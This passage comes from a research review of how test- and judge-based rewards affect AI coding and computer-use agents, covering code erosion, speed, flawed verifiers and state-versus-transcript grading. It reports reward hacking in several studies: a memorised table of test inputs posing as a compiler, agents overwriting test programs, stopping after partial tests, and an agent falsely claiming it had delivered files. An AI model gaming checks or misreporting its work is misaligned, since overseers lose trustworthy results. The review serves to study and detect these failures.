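No model completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, while the share of checkpoints where the core features worked fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The deteriorating code may be responsible, but later checkpoints may also be harder. No agent continued from a clean version for comparison, as agents did in Patel and colleagues' experiment.

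It is also unclear how much erosion itself makes code harder to change. Patel and colleagues found that complexity did not predict failure at the next change, though they studied only one further change. The comparison with open-source projects is also rough, because those projects have long histories and the agents' programs are small and new. SlopCodeBench therefore gives good evidence that agents' code becomes more repetitive and tangled as they extend it, but weaker evidence about how much harder it becomes to change.

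Giving models a list of bad habits to avoid made their code cleaner at first. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, so a reward based on those tests would have favoured the messier code. Of the three models that received this instruction, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The other two models' code started cleaner than it did without the instruction, but still deteriorated.

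### Prompts, analysers and rewards for quality

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the maintainability, efficiency or security of model-written code. Only 70 of them measured any of these qualities besides the one they targeted. Many of the techniques call the model several times, so comparing them with a single attempt is unfair. Kadam re-evaluated ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls as a simple alternative called best-of-n. This method generates n programs, discards any that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser warnings.

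These are the results for one of the models, Gemma 4 31B. Every technique except the single attempt had four calls:

| Technique | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Model judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
| Analyser feedback | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on tests and warnings | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
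| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |

With only one call, the instruction to write good code increased the number of warnings for all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. The instruction seems to help a little in the row that also includes choosing the best of four programs, but that improvement may come from the selection.

Analyser feedback, where the model is given the warnings and asked to fix them, removed more than 60% of the warnings on every model compared with a single attempt. But the resulting code was no less complex overall than best-of-four code, and the judge scored it lower on all four models. Human raters found no clear difference between best-of-four and any other technique.

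Across 440 programs that Kadam rated by hand, the warning count had a correlation of −0.81 with the ratings, so code with fewer warnings tended to be better. However, a model can remove many warnings without improving what people care about, such as a clear structure. Another study in the review found the same problem with a different analyser. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied it.

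Kadam also trained two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and triggered no warnings. Both trained models' programs triggered fewer warnings than best-of-four, but complexity did not clearly change. The judge's score rose slightly for one model and stayed about the same for the other. The programming exercises are short, so they test readability more than the design of a large project.

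A reward for quality alone encourages empty answers, as in PurpCode's security training. In REAL's experiments, a model trained only on the analyser-based quality reward learned to write empty code or comments. REAL added a reward for correctness, but its evaluation measured quality with the same kind of analysis that supplied the quality reward.

A learned reward could cover more than an analyser's rules, but Kadam's review found only five studies that used a reward model in training to improve readability or maintainability. Such a reward is hard to get right because model judges can be unreliable on readability. In one study from the review, their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own judge agreed with human raters much better, but nobody was training a model to raise its score.

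Another option is to reward the agent for how well its code supports later work. A training task could require several changes in a row, as in SlopCodeBench, and base the reward on the tests at the end. A poor early design would then make the reward harder to earn. Runs would take longer, though, and the agent would learn to prepare only for the kinds of change the task designers chose.

More capable models may need less of this training, since Kadam found that they write more maintainable code by default. On FrontierCode, which scores code with both tests and a quality rubric, leading models lost only about 1 to 8 points for poor quality, far less than they lost for security flaws on SusVibes. This result looks much better than METR's, but a model judge applies the rubric, and no maintainer decided whether to merge the code.

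### Twice the output, with no more reverts

Evidence from one company suggests that AI-written code does not cause immediate trouble on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

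The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, often because it broke something) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If the extra code had often broken the product soon after release, both reverts and bug fixes should have been more common.

Developers have little reason to revert a working change just because it is repetitive or hard to follow. They are more likely to leave it in place and spend longer on the next change. Reverting it also becomes harder once other code depends on it. He et al. acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes are short-term metrics that miss maintainability and some defects and incidents.

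The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Some problems that a reviewer would once have caught may therefore have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

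Ten months after the company set its target, AI was writing most of the changes and output was still growing. That growth would be surprising if the new code were already very hard to extend, although better models could have hidden some of the difficulty. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. It found no loss of maintainability, which is some reassurance about code that people write with an assistant, but less about code that an agent writes alone.

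An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which Kadam summarizes, did find a longer-term problem. Development was much faster for a while in open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, but the increase in code complexity and analyser warnings remained after the speed-up faded.

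## Whether training on a check worsens the qualities it omits

Suppose a company trains an agent on tests that check a program's output but not how fast it runs. Speed may drift, because training changes the whole model and the reward doesn't depend on speed. The agent's programs may get slower if slow programs are easier to get right, or faster if becoming a better programmer also leads the agent to pick better algorithms.

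Whether a quality has become worse also depends on the comparison. After training, a model can write faster programs than it did before, but slower ones than it would have written if trained with a fuller check. The cleanest test is to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with checks that differ in only one respect, and then measure the omitted quality separately from the reward. Nobody has yet done this for AppWorld's duplicate payment requests, but researchers have done it for the speed and correctness of code.

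### Tests that stop at small inputs

Programming contests suit this experiment because a slow program can pass small tests and fail large ones. Suppose a program has to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given total. It can compare every pair, or it can go through the list once and look up each number's partner in a table. Both methods are correct. But a list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, while a list of a million has about 500 billion, so the first method runs out of time on the longer list.

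Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained copies of one model with rewards that differed only in the size of the tests:

R_k(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with an input length below 10^k, and 0 otherwise

They used k from 2 to 6, plus a strictest version, R_∞, that ran every test. With k = 2, the reward excluded any input of length 100 or more. All the copies started from the same saved model and trained on the same collection of contest problems. They repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings: reasoning and then writing a program, calling Python along the way, and working as an agent in a terminal. They then ran the full tests on every copy's solutions to new problems.

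On hard problems, the copies trained with loose rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those trained with strict rewards wrote more that crashed or gave wrong answers. Late in training, all of them solved nearly the same share of the problems.

A loose reward never penalizes a fast program, since a program that passes all the tests also passes the small ones. It produces slow code because it rewards slow programs equally. Take a GRPO group of eight attempts, with these advantages:

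| Attempts | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two fast, correct programs | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Two slow, correct programs | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong programs | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The strict reward gives a slow, correct program the same score as a wrong one. It therefore discourages the simple method even on problems where the model can't yet get the fast method right. This would explain why wrong answers replace slow programs.

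A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so some of this pattern could have come from labeling errors. To check, Zheng and colleagues reran the programs that had hit a time or memory limit, allowing them 100 times as long, and between 16% and 40% then passed every test. A model judge assessed those that still hit a limit, and people reviewed the cases where its votes disagreed. Across both stages, 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures were found to come from incorrect programs. Correcting the labels barely changed the trade-off.

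The trade-off also depended on how hard the problems were for the model. It appeared only on hard problems with the 32-billion-parameter model, but already on medium ones with a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that an omitted attribute suffers when it competes with the rewarded ones, since a model can write code that is both correct and fast when a problem is well within its ability.

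This is good evidence that a model gives up speed when the tests don't require it, at least in contest programming. But the experiment compares the rewards only with one another, so it doesn't show that the loosely trained copies wrote slower programs than the model did before training. The tendency to write slow code was also fairly easy to adjust after training. Zheng and colleagues subtracted the parameters of a loosely trained copy from those of a strictly trained one, and moved the strict copy further in that direction. On problems that the strict copy solved both before and after this change, its programs became 1.14 times as fast on average. Moving the parameters much further made the output unusable.

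### Adding speed to the reward

If a model neglects speed because the reward omits it, adding speed should help. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained the model Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks, each of which came with a simple baseline program and a faster one by an expert. They scored a correct program by how much of the difference in running time it closed:

E = (T_baseline − T_model) / (T_baseline − T_expert), limited to between 0 and 1

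Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the model's program 4. The model's program saves 6 seconds and the expert's saves 8, so E is 6/8, or 0.75. The reward is E plus 0.16 for beating the baseline, with another 0.10 for matching the expert. This program beats only the baseline, so it earns 0.91. A correct program that takes 12 seconds earns 0.15, the minimum for a correct program. Wrong programs earn between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they compile and run, so they always earn less than correct ones, however fast they are.

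On 306 new tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. The average of E, counting failures as zero, rose from 8.1% to 38.6%. Dividing these averages by the shares of correct programs gives an average E among correct programs of 73% before training and 71% after. Most of the gain in efficiency therefore came from more programs working, not from working programs becoming faster. However, the trained model solved many more tasks, so the two groups of correct programs aren't directly comparable.

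Jing and colleagues also trained copies with a test-only reward and a runtime-only reward, and report that the full reward was more reliable than either. The comparison with the test-only reward doesn't isolate the value of rewarding speed, because the full reward, unlike the test-only reward, also gives failed programs partial credit.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training for speed need not reduce correctness. The researchers counted a contest program as a success only if it was correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model's success rate was 30.7% after ordinary training with a reward for passing tests, and 50.4% after training with their best speed-aware reward. The share of programs that were correct, regardless of speed, stayed about the same.

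Adding an omitted quality to the check can damage the quality it already tested if the new measurement is poor. When the researchers rewarded shorter total running time, success on the speed measure rose by 15%, but correctness fell by 2% to 4%. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so small disturbances in timing could decide the reward. Rerunning unchanged code on the busy training machines moved its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points. To avoid these problems, the researchers had to build longer tests, run them on separate machines and first try out many possible rewards in a simulator.

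### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A slow program that passes small tests is a false positive if its owner needs speed, so research on faulty checks helps explain when an omission does harm. In Gupta and Joshi's account, described earlier, random errors weaken the training signal by the factor J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

A model can learn even from a weak signal. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed 50% of the rewards, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn.

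Random errors aren't always harmless. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. The theory also implies that enough extra computing should make up for random errors. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small models on school mathematics, the accuracy gap from these errors persisted even when each question got many more attempts.

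An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, which a model can learn to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with planted errors of this kind in arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi give these results:

| Check used in training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% |
| Also passes wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | 64.3% |
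| Also passes wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6% |

The damage depended on how much the trigger word improved the chance of a reward and how often the model already used it. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time and a certain word guarantees a pass, using the word raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points. If the word works only half the time, the gain is 20 points. If the model never writes the word, it never earns the extra reward, so training can't reinforce the habit. In the experiments, the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

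Occasionally using an accurate check only partly solves the problem. Using one every tenth training step let the model recover from the milder errors, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a theoretical analysis of when training will raise the check's reward while correctness falls. Its proposed correction relies on auditing some answers for true correctness.

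False negatives can also change a model's behaviour. When a check rejected correct answers written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese because this was an easy way to avoid the faulty rejections. The check had unintentionally rewarded a change of language, which a benchmark that scored only the mathematics could miss.

A habit is more likely to spread if it is rewarded on many tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that models hacked more when they could exploit the same flaw across many prompts, and that the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A missing speed limit is such a flaw, because slow methods are rewarded on every task in the collection, whereas a missing test for one unusual input affects only one task.

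### Leaky tests with little measurable harm

Zhang studied more scattered flaws, using existing gaps in the tests for a set of short Python exercises. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with the original tests, about three per exercise, and another with roughly 105 generated tests per exercise. Both copies trained on the same 250 exercises, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds.

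The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new exercises, however, the copy trained with larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher, and the difference was probably no more than 0.75 points, according to the statistical analysis. Zhang scored both copies with larger test sets, which should, if anything, have favoured the copy trained with them. Results were similar for two other small models.

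Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger tests would have rejected and found that about 48% were genuinely wrong, so this result wasn't due to the weak tests making only trivial mistakes. But the model made the same mistakes before training, and their share of the rewards didn't grow. The largest category of errors contained 55 different wrong programs, with no sign of a common trick for the model to learn.

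The result is reassuring about ordinary gaps in tests of short exercises, but Zhang limits it to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. More capable agents might find patterns that these models missed.

*Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous 2026 study cited by Abrich, found a larger decline. Making half of the training checks too permissive lowered the agents' true capability by 7 points.

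Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, report a much bigger effect when agents exploit the check. During training, their system repairs an environment after an agent finds a way to cheat in it, but leaves the reward for the cheating run unchanged so that the agent has no reason to hide what it did. In 20 controlled experiments, the repairs cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that agents solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%, evidently because agents were learning to do the work instead of learning to cheat.

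In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for weak checks in a public collection of 14,399 command-line environments. GPT-5.4 judged 40.4% of the checks too weak. One task required a program in C that used several specified system features, but its check covered only the process name, the output files and some totals, so a program in another language could have passed.

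Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 environments. Training on these gave gains that were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than the gains from training on the whole collection. The difference can't be attributed to better checks alone, because the researchers also removed tasks with unclear instructions and tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in both of two attempts. Some weak checks probably remained, since Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 15 environments that GPT-5.4 had approved and approved only six.

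Another of their experiments shows how a model's starting skills affect what it learns from a flawed reward. The agent received partial credit based on the fraction of tests it passed. During training, its reward and its scores on similar tasks rose, but its performance on other benchmarks fell. It had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. When trained with the same reward, a model that had first imitated a wider range of example runs improved on the other benchmarks. It could already do more of the work, so it had less to gain from stopping early.

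### Visible and hidden tests as projects grow

Large projects give an agent more ways to pass tests without building a working system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features but added no requirements beyond the specification. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked table joins and row grouping separately, while a hidden test used both in one query.

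Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the project. The 90th-percentile gap increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so projects of similar size could have quite different gaps.

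One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but couldn't share data. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. Hidden tests are harder to pass because they require several features to work at once. If three features each work on 90% of inputs and fail independently, all three work together only about 73% of the time. An agent that had ordinary bugs but wasn't gaming the tests would therefore show a gap too.

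SpecBench tests finished models without updating their parameters, so it can't show how training on the visible tests would change them. It does show that such training could reward a memorized table as much as a real compiler. Giving agents more rounds to revise their code didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

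### Habits that spread beyond the task

Training on a flawed check can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, using training environments from real model development. They told models how to exploit the checks either in the prompt or through earlier training on synthetic documents that described the testing environment, according to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026).

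The models learned to hack the checks, and this led to broader misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour outside the tasks where they had cheated, even though no check had rewarded that behaviour. The result shows that an omitted quality can get worse even when it doesn't compete for effort and its decline doesn't help the model pass. It doesn't show how often a model would discover the exploits by itself, because these models had information about them in advance.

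Zhang suggests that this kind of spread depends on the model's behaviour counting as cheating. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them might not have the same effect. On this view, rewarding a slow program is much less dangerous than rewarding a model for tampering with its tests, even if the check gives both the same score.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in a small coding environment where a model can overwrite the test program. Six models first imitated example runs, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. The hacking also carried over to other coding benchmarks not used in training.

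Drift can also happen without any cheating, as when Tülu 3's safety score fell slightly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, errors in a mathematics check lowered a small Llama model's score on a separate question-answering benchmark from 73.9 to 43.9. The training algorithm can also contribute. Kadam cites evidence that GRPO is biased toward longer responses, especially when they are wrong. This bias might also make code more verbose, but Kadam knows of no study that has measured the connection directly.

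### What improves in stronger models

Training on a check may improve some of the qualities it omits, because the skills that help an agent pass can also improve those qualities. For example, an agent that inspects a project before editing it is more likely to fix a bug and less likely to break something else. Yao and colleagues found signs of such general skills. After training on only two types of task, debugging and systems work, their agent solved 49.2% of held-out tasks across eight types, up from 32.3%. It improved on all six types it hadn't trained on.

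A habit that accompanies success doesn't necessarily cause it. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, so Yao and colleagues rewarded checking directly. The trained agent checked more often but did no better overall. A penalty for repeating unhelpful commands did improve performance.

The broadest evidence of improvement is Kadam's finding that, among thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. If training on tests generally harmed every quality the tests omit, maintainability and security should have suffered too. The efficiency finding is consistent with the contest experiments and with a result that Chambon and colleagues cite. On a benchmark of real software projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speed-up.

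However, comparing different models can't isolate the effect of the reward. Stronger models may also have more parameters, better training data, more human feedback and separate training on security or code style. Yao and colleagues point out that leading developers disclose little about how they design their training environments. Suppose better data raises a model's maintainability score by 10 points and training on tests lowers it by 4. The new model would still score 6 points higher, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the 4-point loss.

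Efficiency may have stayed flat because tests ignored it, because efficient code was rare in the training data, or because developers put their effort elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues could attribute the change in speed to the tests because they trained copies of the same model on the same problems. Le and colleagues similarly compared FALCON with other security scores on the same two small models. Both experiments measured code quality on fairly short programs, where a tangled design or a careless change to a distant file has little chance to cause trouble.

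## Whether checking the environment tells more than judging the transcript

A careless change to a distant file can lower the reward only if the grader detects it. A grader, whether a program or a model, can check the transcript, the environment, or both. The transcript gap is the difference between what the transcript shows and what the run did to the environment.

Graders miss faults either because they lack evidence or because they have no condition that covers the fault, and checking the environment helps only with the first problem. Suppose an agent has to save a report, and its last screenshot shows a click on "Save". If the disk was full and the report wasn't saved, a check that looks for the file will fail the run, even if the transcript shows no sign of the problem. But if the agent saved the report and also deleted an old backup from the same folder, a check with no condition about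 backups will pass the run, even though the check searched that folder.

### What each kind of reward can distinguish

Let x be the instruction, h the transcript, s₀ the state of the environment at the start, and s_T its state at the end. A reward can use some or all of these:

| Reward computed from | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The transcript | x, h |
| The final state | x, s_T |
| The change of state | x, s₀, s_T |
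| Everything together | x, h, s₀, s_T |

If two runs give a grader identical inputs, it has no basis for preferring one to the other. This is true of programs and of models, however capable. The next table shows whether each source contains evidence of a fault:

| What happened | Transcript | Final state | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A save failed without an error message | No | Yes | Yes |
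| The required record already existed, and the agent did nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent cancelled a series of meetings by mistake, then recreated it exactly | Yes | No | No |
| The agent refunded the right amount but skipped the required eligibility check | Yes | No | No |

The case in the second row occurs in practice. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training environments that a coding agent had built. In one of them, the agent in training had to use a valid qualification record to issue a permit. The check gave 0.2 points for a record that was in the system from the start, so an agent that made no tool calls still earned 0.2. If every run in a GRPO group did nothing, the group would provide no training signal.

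A check avoids this problem if it compares the whole final state with the expected one, as τ-bench's does. Every run of a task starts from the same known state, so the comparison also shows what changed. Whether a check tests the final state or the change in state matters mainly when it looks up only a few facts.

A "yes" in the table means only that the evidence is available. The grader still has to check it against the right condition. Studies that compare a state check with a transcript judge often change both the evidence and the grader, because the state check is a program and the judge is a model. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the grader rather than the evidence.

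### Evidence the transcript lacks

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on 120 completed OpenComputer runs. Human annotators decided whether each run had succeeded. The checkers and a model judge then scored the runs against the same checklist. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined screenshots from those steps. It could request more screenshots.

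| Grader | Agreed with people on the whole task | Agreed with people on single checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |
| Model judge | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |

Small visual differences can mislead the judge. In one example, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looked almost right, but a program that reads the workbook can check the exact contents of each cell. Terminals cause a similar problem, because a screenshot shows only part of the output and the line reporting an error may have scrolled out of view.

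A state check can also grade agents that work in very different ways. On 343 tasks, Wei and colleagues used their checkers to compare agents that click through a desktop with one that types commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.0% of the tasks by clicking and 67.2% by typing commands. A judge that relies on screenshots would have had little evidence for grading the runs that used typed commands.

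A model judge helped make the checkers this accurate. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a model judge the results. On 159 tasks, the judge and the checker disagreed about at least one condition. The checker was wrong on 76 of these, and an automatic procedure repaired 68. On the 120 runs that people had labelled, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 95 of the 120 runs (79.2%), so the repairs account for more than half of the checkers' final lead.

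One repair involved darktable, a photo-editing program. An agent had correctly tagged three images, but the checker marked four of the ten conditions as failed because it looked for the list of tags in the wrong database file. The judge could see the tags on the screen, so the transcript was more informative here than the state check, even though the correct state was stored on the same computer.

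Wei and colleagues also excluded 17 tasks with conditions that a program couldn't fully check, and a judge might have done better on these. For example, a program may not reliably tell whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect the right two boxes. Because both graders used the same checklist, the experiment can't show which would be better at noticing a problem that the checklist omits.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 tasks in a computer's actual calendar, email, notes and reminders, and a program checks the resulting state. In a second version of each task, the agent described the expected changes in text instead of making them. Average scores rose from 59.78 to 66.71 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.74 to 64.57 for Qwen3.5-Plus.

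These gains of five to seven points show that describing a change is easier than making it, but they don't measure how often a transcript judge would wrongly credit a change that wasn't made, because the agents performed two different versions of each task. The result also depends on a few extreme cases. In seven of the 80 pairs of runs, execution failed in the real environment, and the text version scored an average of 76.57 points higher. These seven pairs account for more than the whole net difference.

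Across the 11 models that Liang and colleagues tested, 95.4% of unsuccessful runs had a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to an application. Agents often produced plausible intermediate results without making the required update. A judge given only those results could easily mistake such a run for a success.

### Evidence that a judge has but misses

A judge can also fail when the transcript contains all the evidence it needs. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 tasks, many of them involving simulated services such as email and calendars. Of these tasks, 86 had rules against particular actions, such as closing a support ticket before solving the problem. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the services' logs against these rules, and a single forbidden action reduces the score to zero.

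In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. An agent that writes to one of them without asking breaks a rule. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts at this task.

Ye and colleagues gave a model judge the full transcript, with every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 37 of the 96 safety violations that the program found. Missing evidence doesn't seem to explain this. In a smaller test covering five models, the judge missed 12 of 27 violations. When the researchers added the complete service logs, it missed the same 12 and wrongly flagged two of 50 clean runs. Human reviewers who didn't know which grader had flagged a run agreed with the program on all 12.

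This is good evidence for using programs to apply explicit rules, but weaker evidence for checking the environment's state, because the rules match the agent's actions rather than the final state. The test also counted only violations that a rule had caught, so the judge would have received no credit for noticing harm that no rule covered.

Model judges did much better at scoring open-ended qualities, such as how good a text is. On 300 such items, the judges that Claw-Eval uses gave exactly the same score as people 95% of the time. These judges had a reference for each item, so they didn't have to determine what mattered.

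An experiment in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why judges overlook evidence. It used 123 runs by desktop, web and phone agents in which a single screenshot was enough to determine the outcome. The judge's input always included that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered the judge's F1 score from 68 to 61, but adding meaningless images that took up the same amount of space didn't lower it.

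The extra screenshots made this judge more likely to accept a run. It accepted slightly more of the successful runs, but the share of accepted runs that had succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Giving a judge the full transcript can therefore make its verdicts worse, even when the transcript contains the answer.

People also find some transcripts hard to judge. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 runs, choosing cases where their own judge was unsure of the outcome. An independent expert, given the same instruction, screenshots and actions as a judge would see, agreed with the final label on only 80.9% of the runs. The final labels had gone through more extensive human review. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary runs, but human labels based on transcripts aren't a perfect standard.

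### What only the transcript shows

In another environment that Huang and colleagues examined, an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report the delivery status accurately. In two runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. The agent apologized and explained the problem in one run, but in the other it claimed that it had already delivered the clips.

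Both agents later got permission and completed the delivery, so both earned full reward. The check required the right clips, an approved receipt, no unrelated deliveries and an unchanged catalogue. It did not include the conversation, and by the end of the run the state being checked contained no trace of the false claim.

All the recorded runs in this environment earned full reward, so they would have given GRPO no training signal. On a task that agents sometimes fail, training would reinforce the false claim along with the rest of the successful run.

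Ye and colleagues examined 648 cases in which a model had failed the same task three times and assigned each case a main cause. In 2.5% of them, the main cause was that the agent had reported an action it never carried out. This figure gives some idea of how often agents make such false claims, but it excludes claims in runs that eventually succeed, as in the audio task. A final-state check is least likely to detect false claims in those runs.

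A state check can also miss a skipped step, as when τ-bench passes an agent that issues a refund without first asking the customer to confirm. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how well model judges detect such faults. The test started with 100 correct runs by a scripted agent at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 copies of these runs, so each faulty run could be compared with the correct run it came from.

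In four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct version. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct versions equally often because its input was the same for both, so these rates don't show that it could detect the faults.

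Mohammadi therefore uses a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags 60% of faulty runs and 60% of the originals has a Δ of zero, because it can't tell them apart. The same 14-billion-parameter model did much better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one:

| Result | Judge sees request and reply | Judge checks every step |
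|---|---|---|
| Δ for faults that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | +1.00 |
| Δ for an invented promise in the reply | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| Correct runs wrongly flagged | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent still issued the right refund or passed the case to a person as required. A check of only that outcome would pass all 175. The judge that checked every step caught 76.6% of them. It caught all the faults in the agent's actions but missed most of the invented promises, even though they were plainly visible.

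These results come from planted faults in one simple environment, and the model is old and small. An even smaller model flagged every correct run as faulty. The better judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of all runs were faulty, only about 55% of the runs it flagged would contain a fault, so using its verdicts as a penalty would punish many correct runs.

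Programs can also read the record of actions. SABench does this to find unauthorized writes, and the Qwen Team's monitor does it to find cheating. In a third environment, Huang and colleagues' system had to check that an agent archived certain files before deleting them. The first version of the check passed a run that made an extra, forbidden archive. The repaired version compares the complete final set of files with the expected set, which rejects the extra archive, and checks the order of actions, which catches a file deleted before it was archived.

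Rules about what an agent has to say are harder to write. Another task required the agent to find out which booking the customer meant before cancelling it. An agent could pass by guessing the right booking, so the system added a rule that the agent must ask the customer first. That rule initially required a question mark, which would have rejected "Please tell me which booking you mean." A later version no longer required the question mark. Mohammadi had a similar problem with a rule for the order of tool calls. The rule caught all 50 planted faults of one type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed.

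### A model judge as the training reward

Wan and colleagues found a case in which state checks didn't train better agents than a transcript judge, which is some evidence that state checks aren't always more informative. Their judge, SeekJudge, runs on a 9-billion-parameter model and is given only the transcript. To avoid examining too many images at once, it first turns each step into a short text entry. It then uses the resulting timeline to generate questions about particular screenshots, and answers each question from a single image.

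They trained two small agents with GRPO on desktop tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark. The tasks involved a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system, and each agent trained separately on each kind. The researchers compared OSWorld's own rule-based checks with SeekJudge and two other model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. These are the averages over the six combinations of agent and task type:

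| Reward used in training | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 51.4% | 26.5% |
| SeekJudge | 43.9% | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 30.2% | 24.1% |

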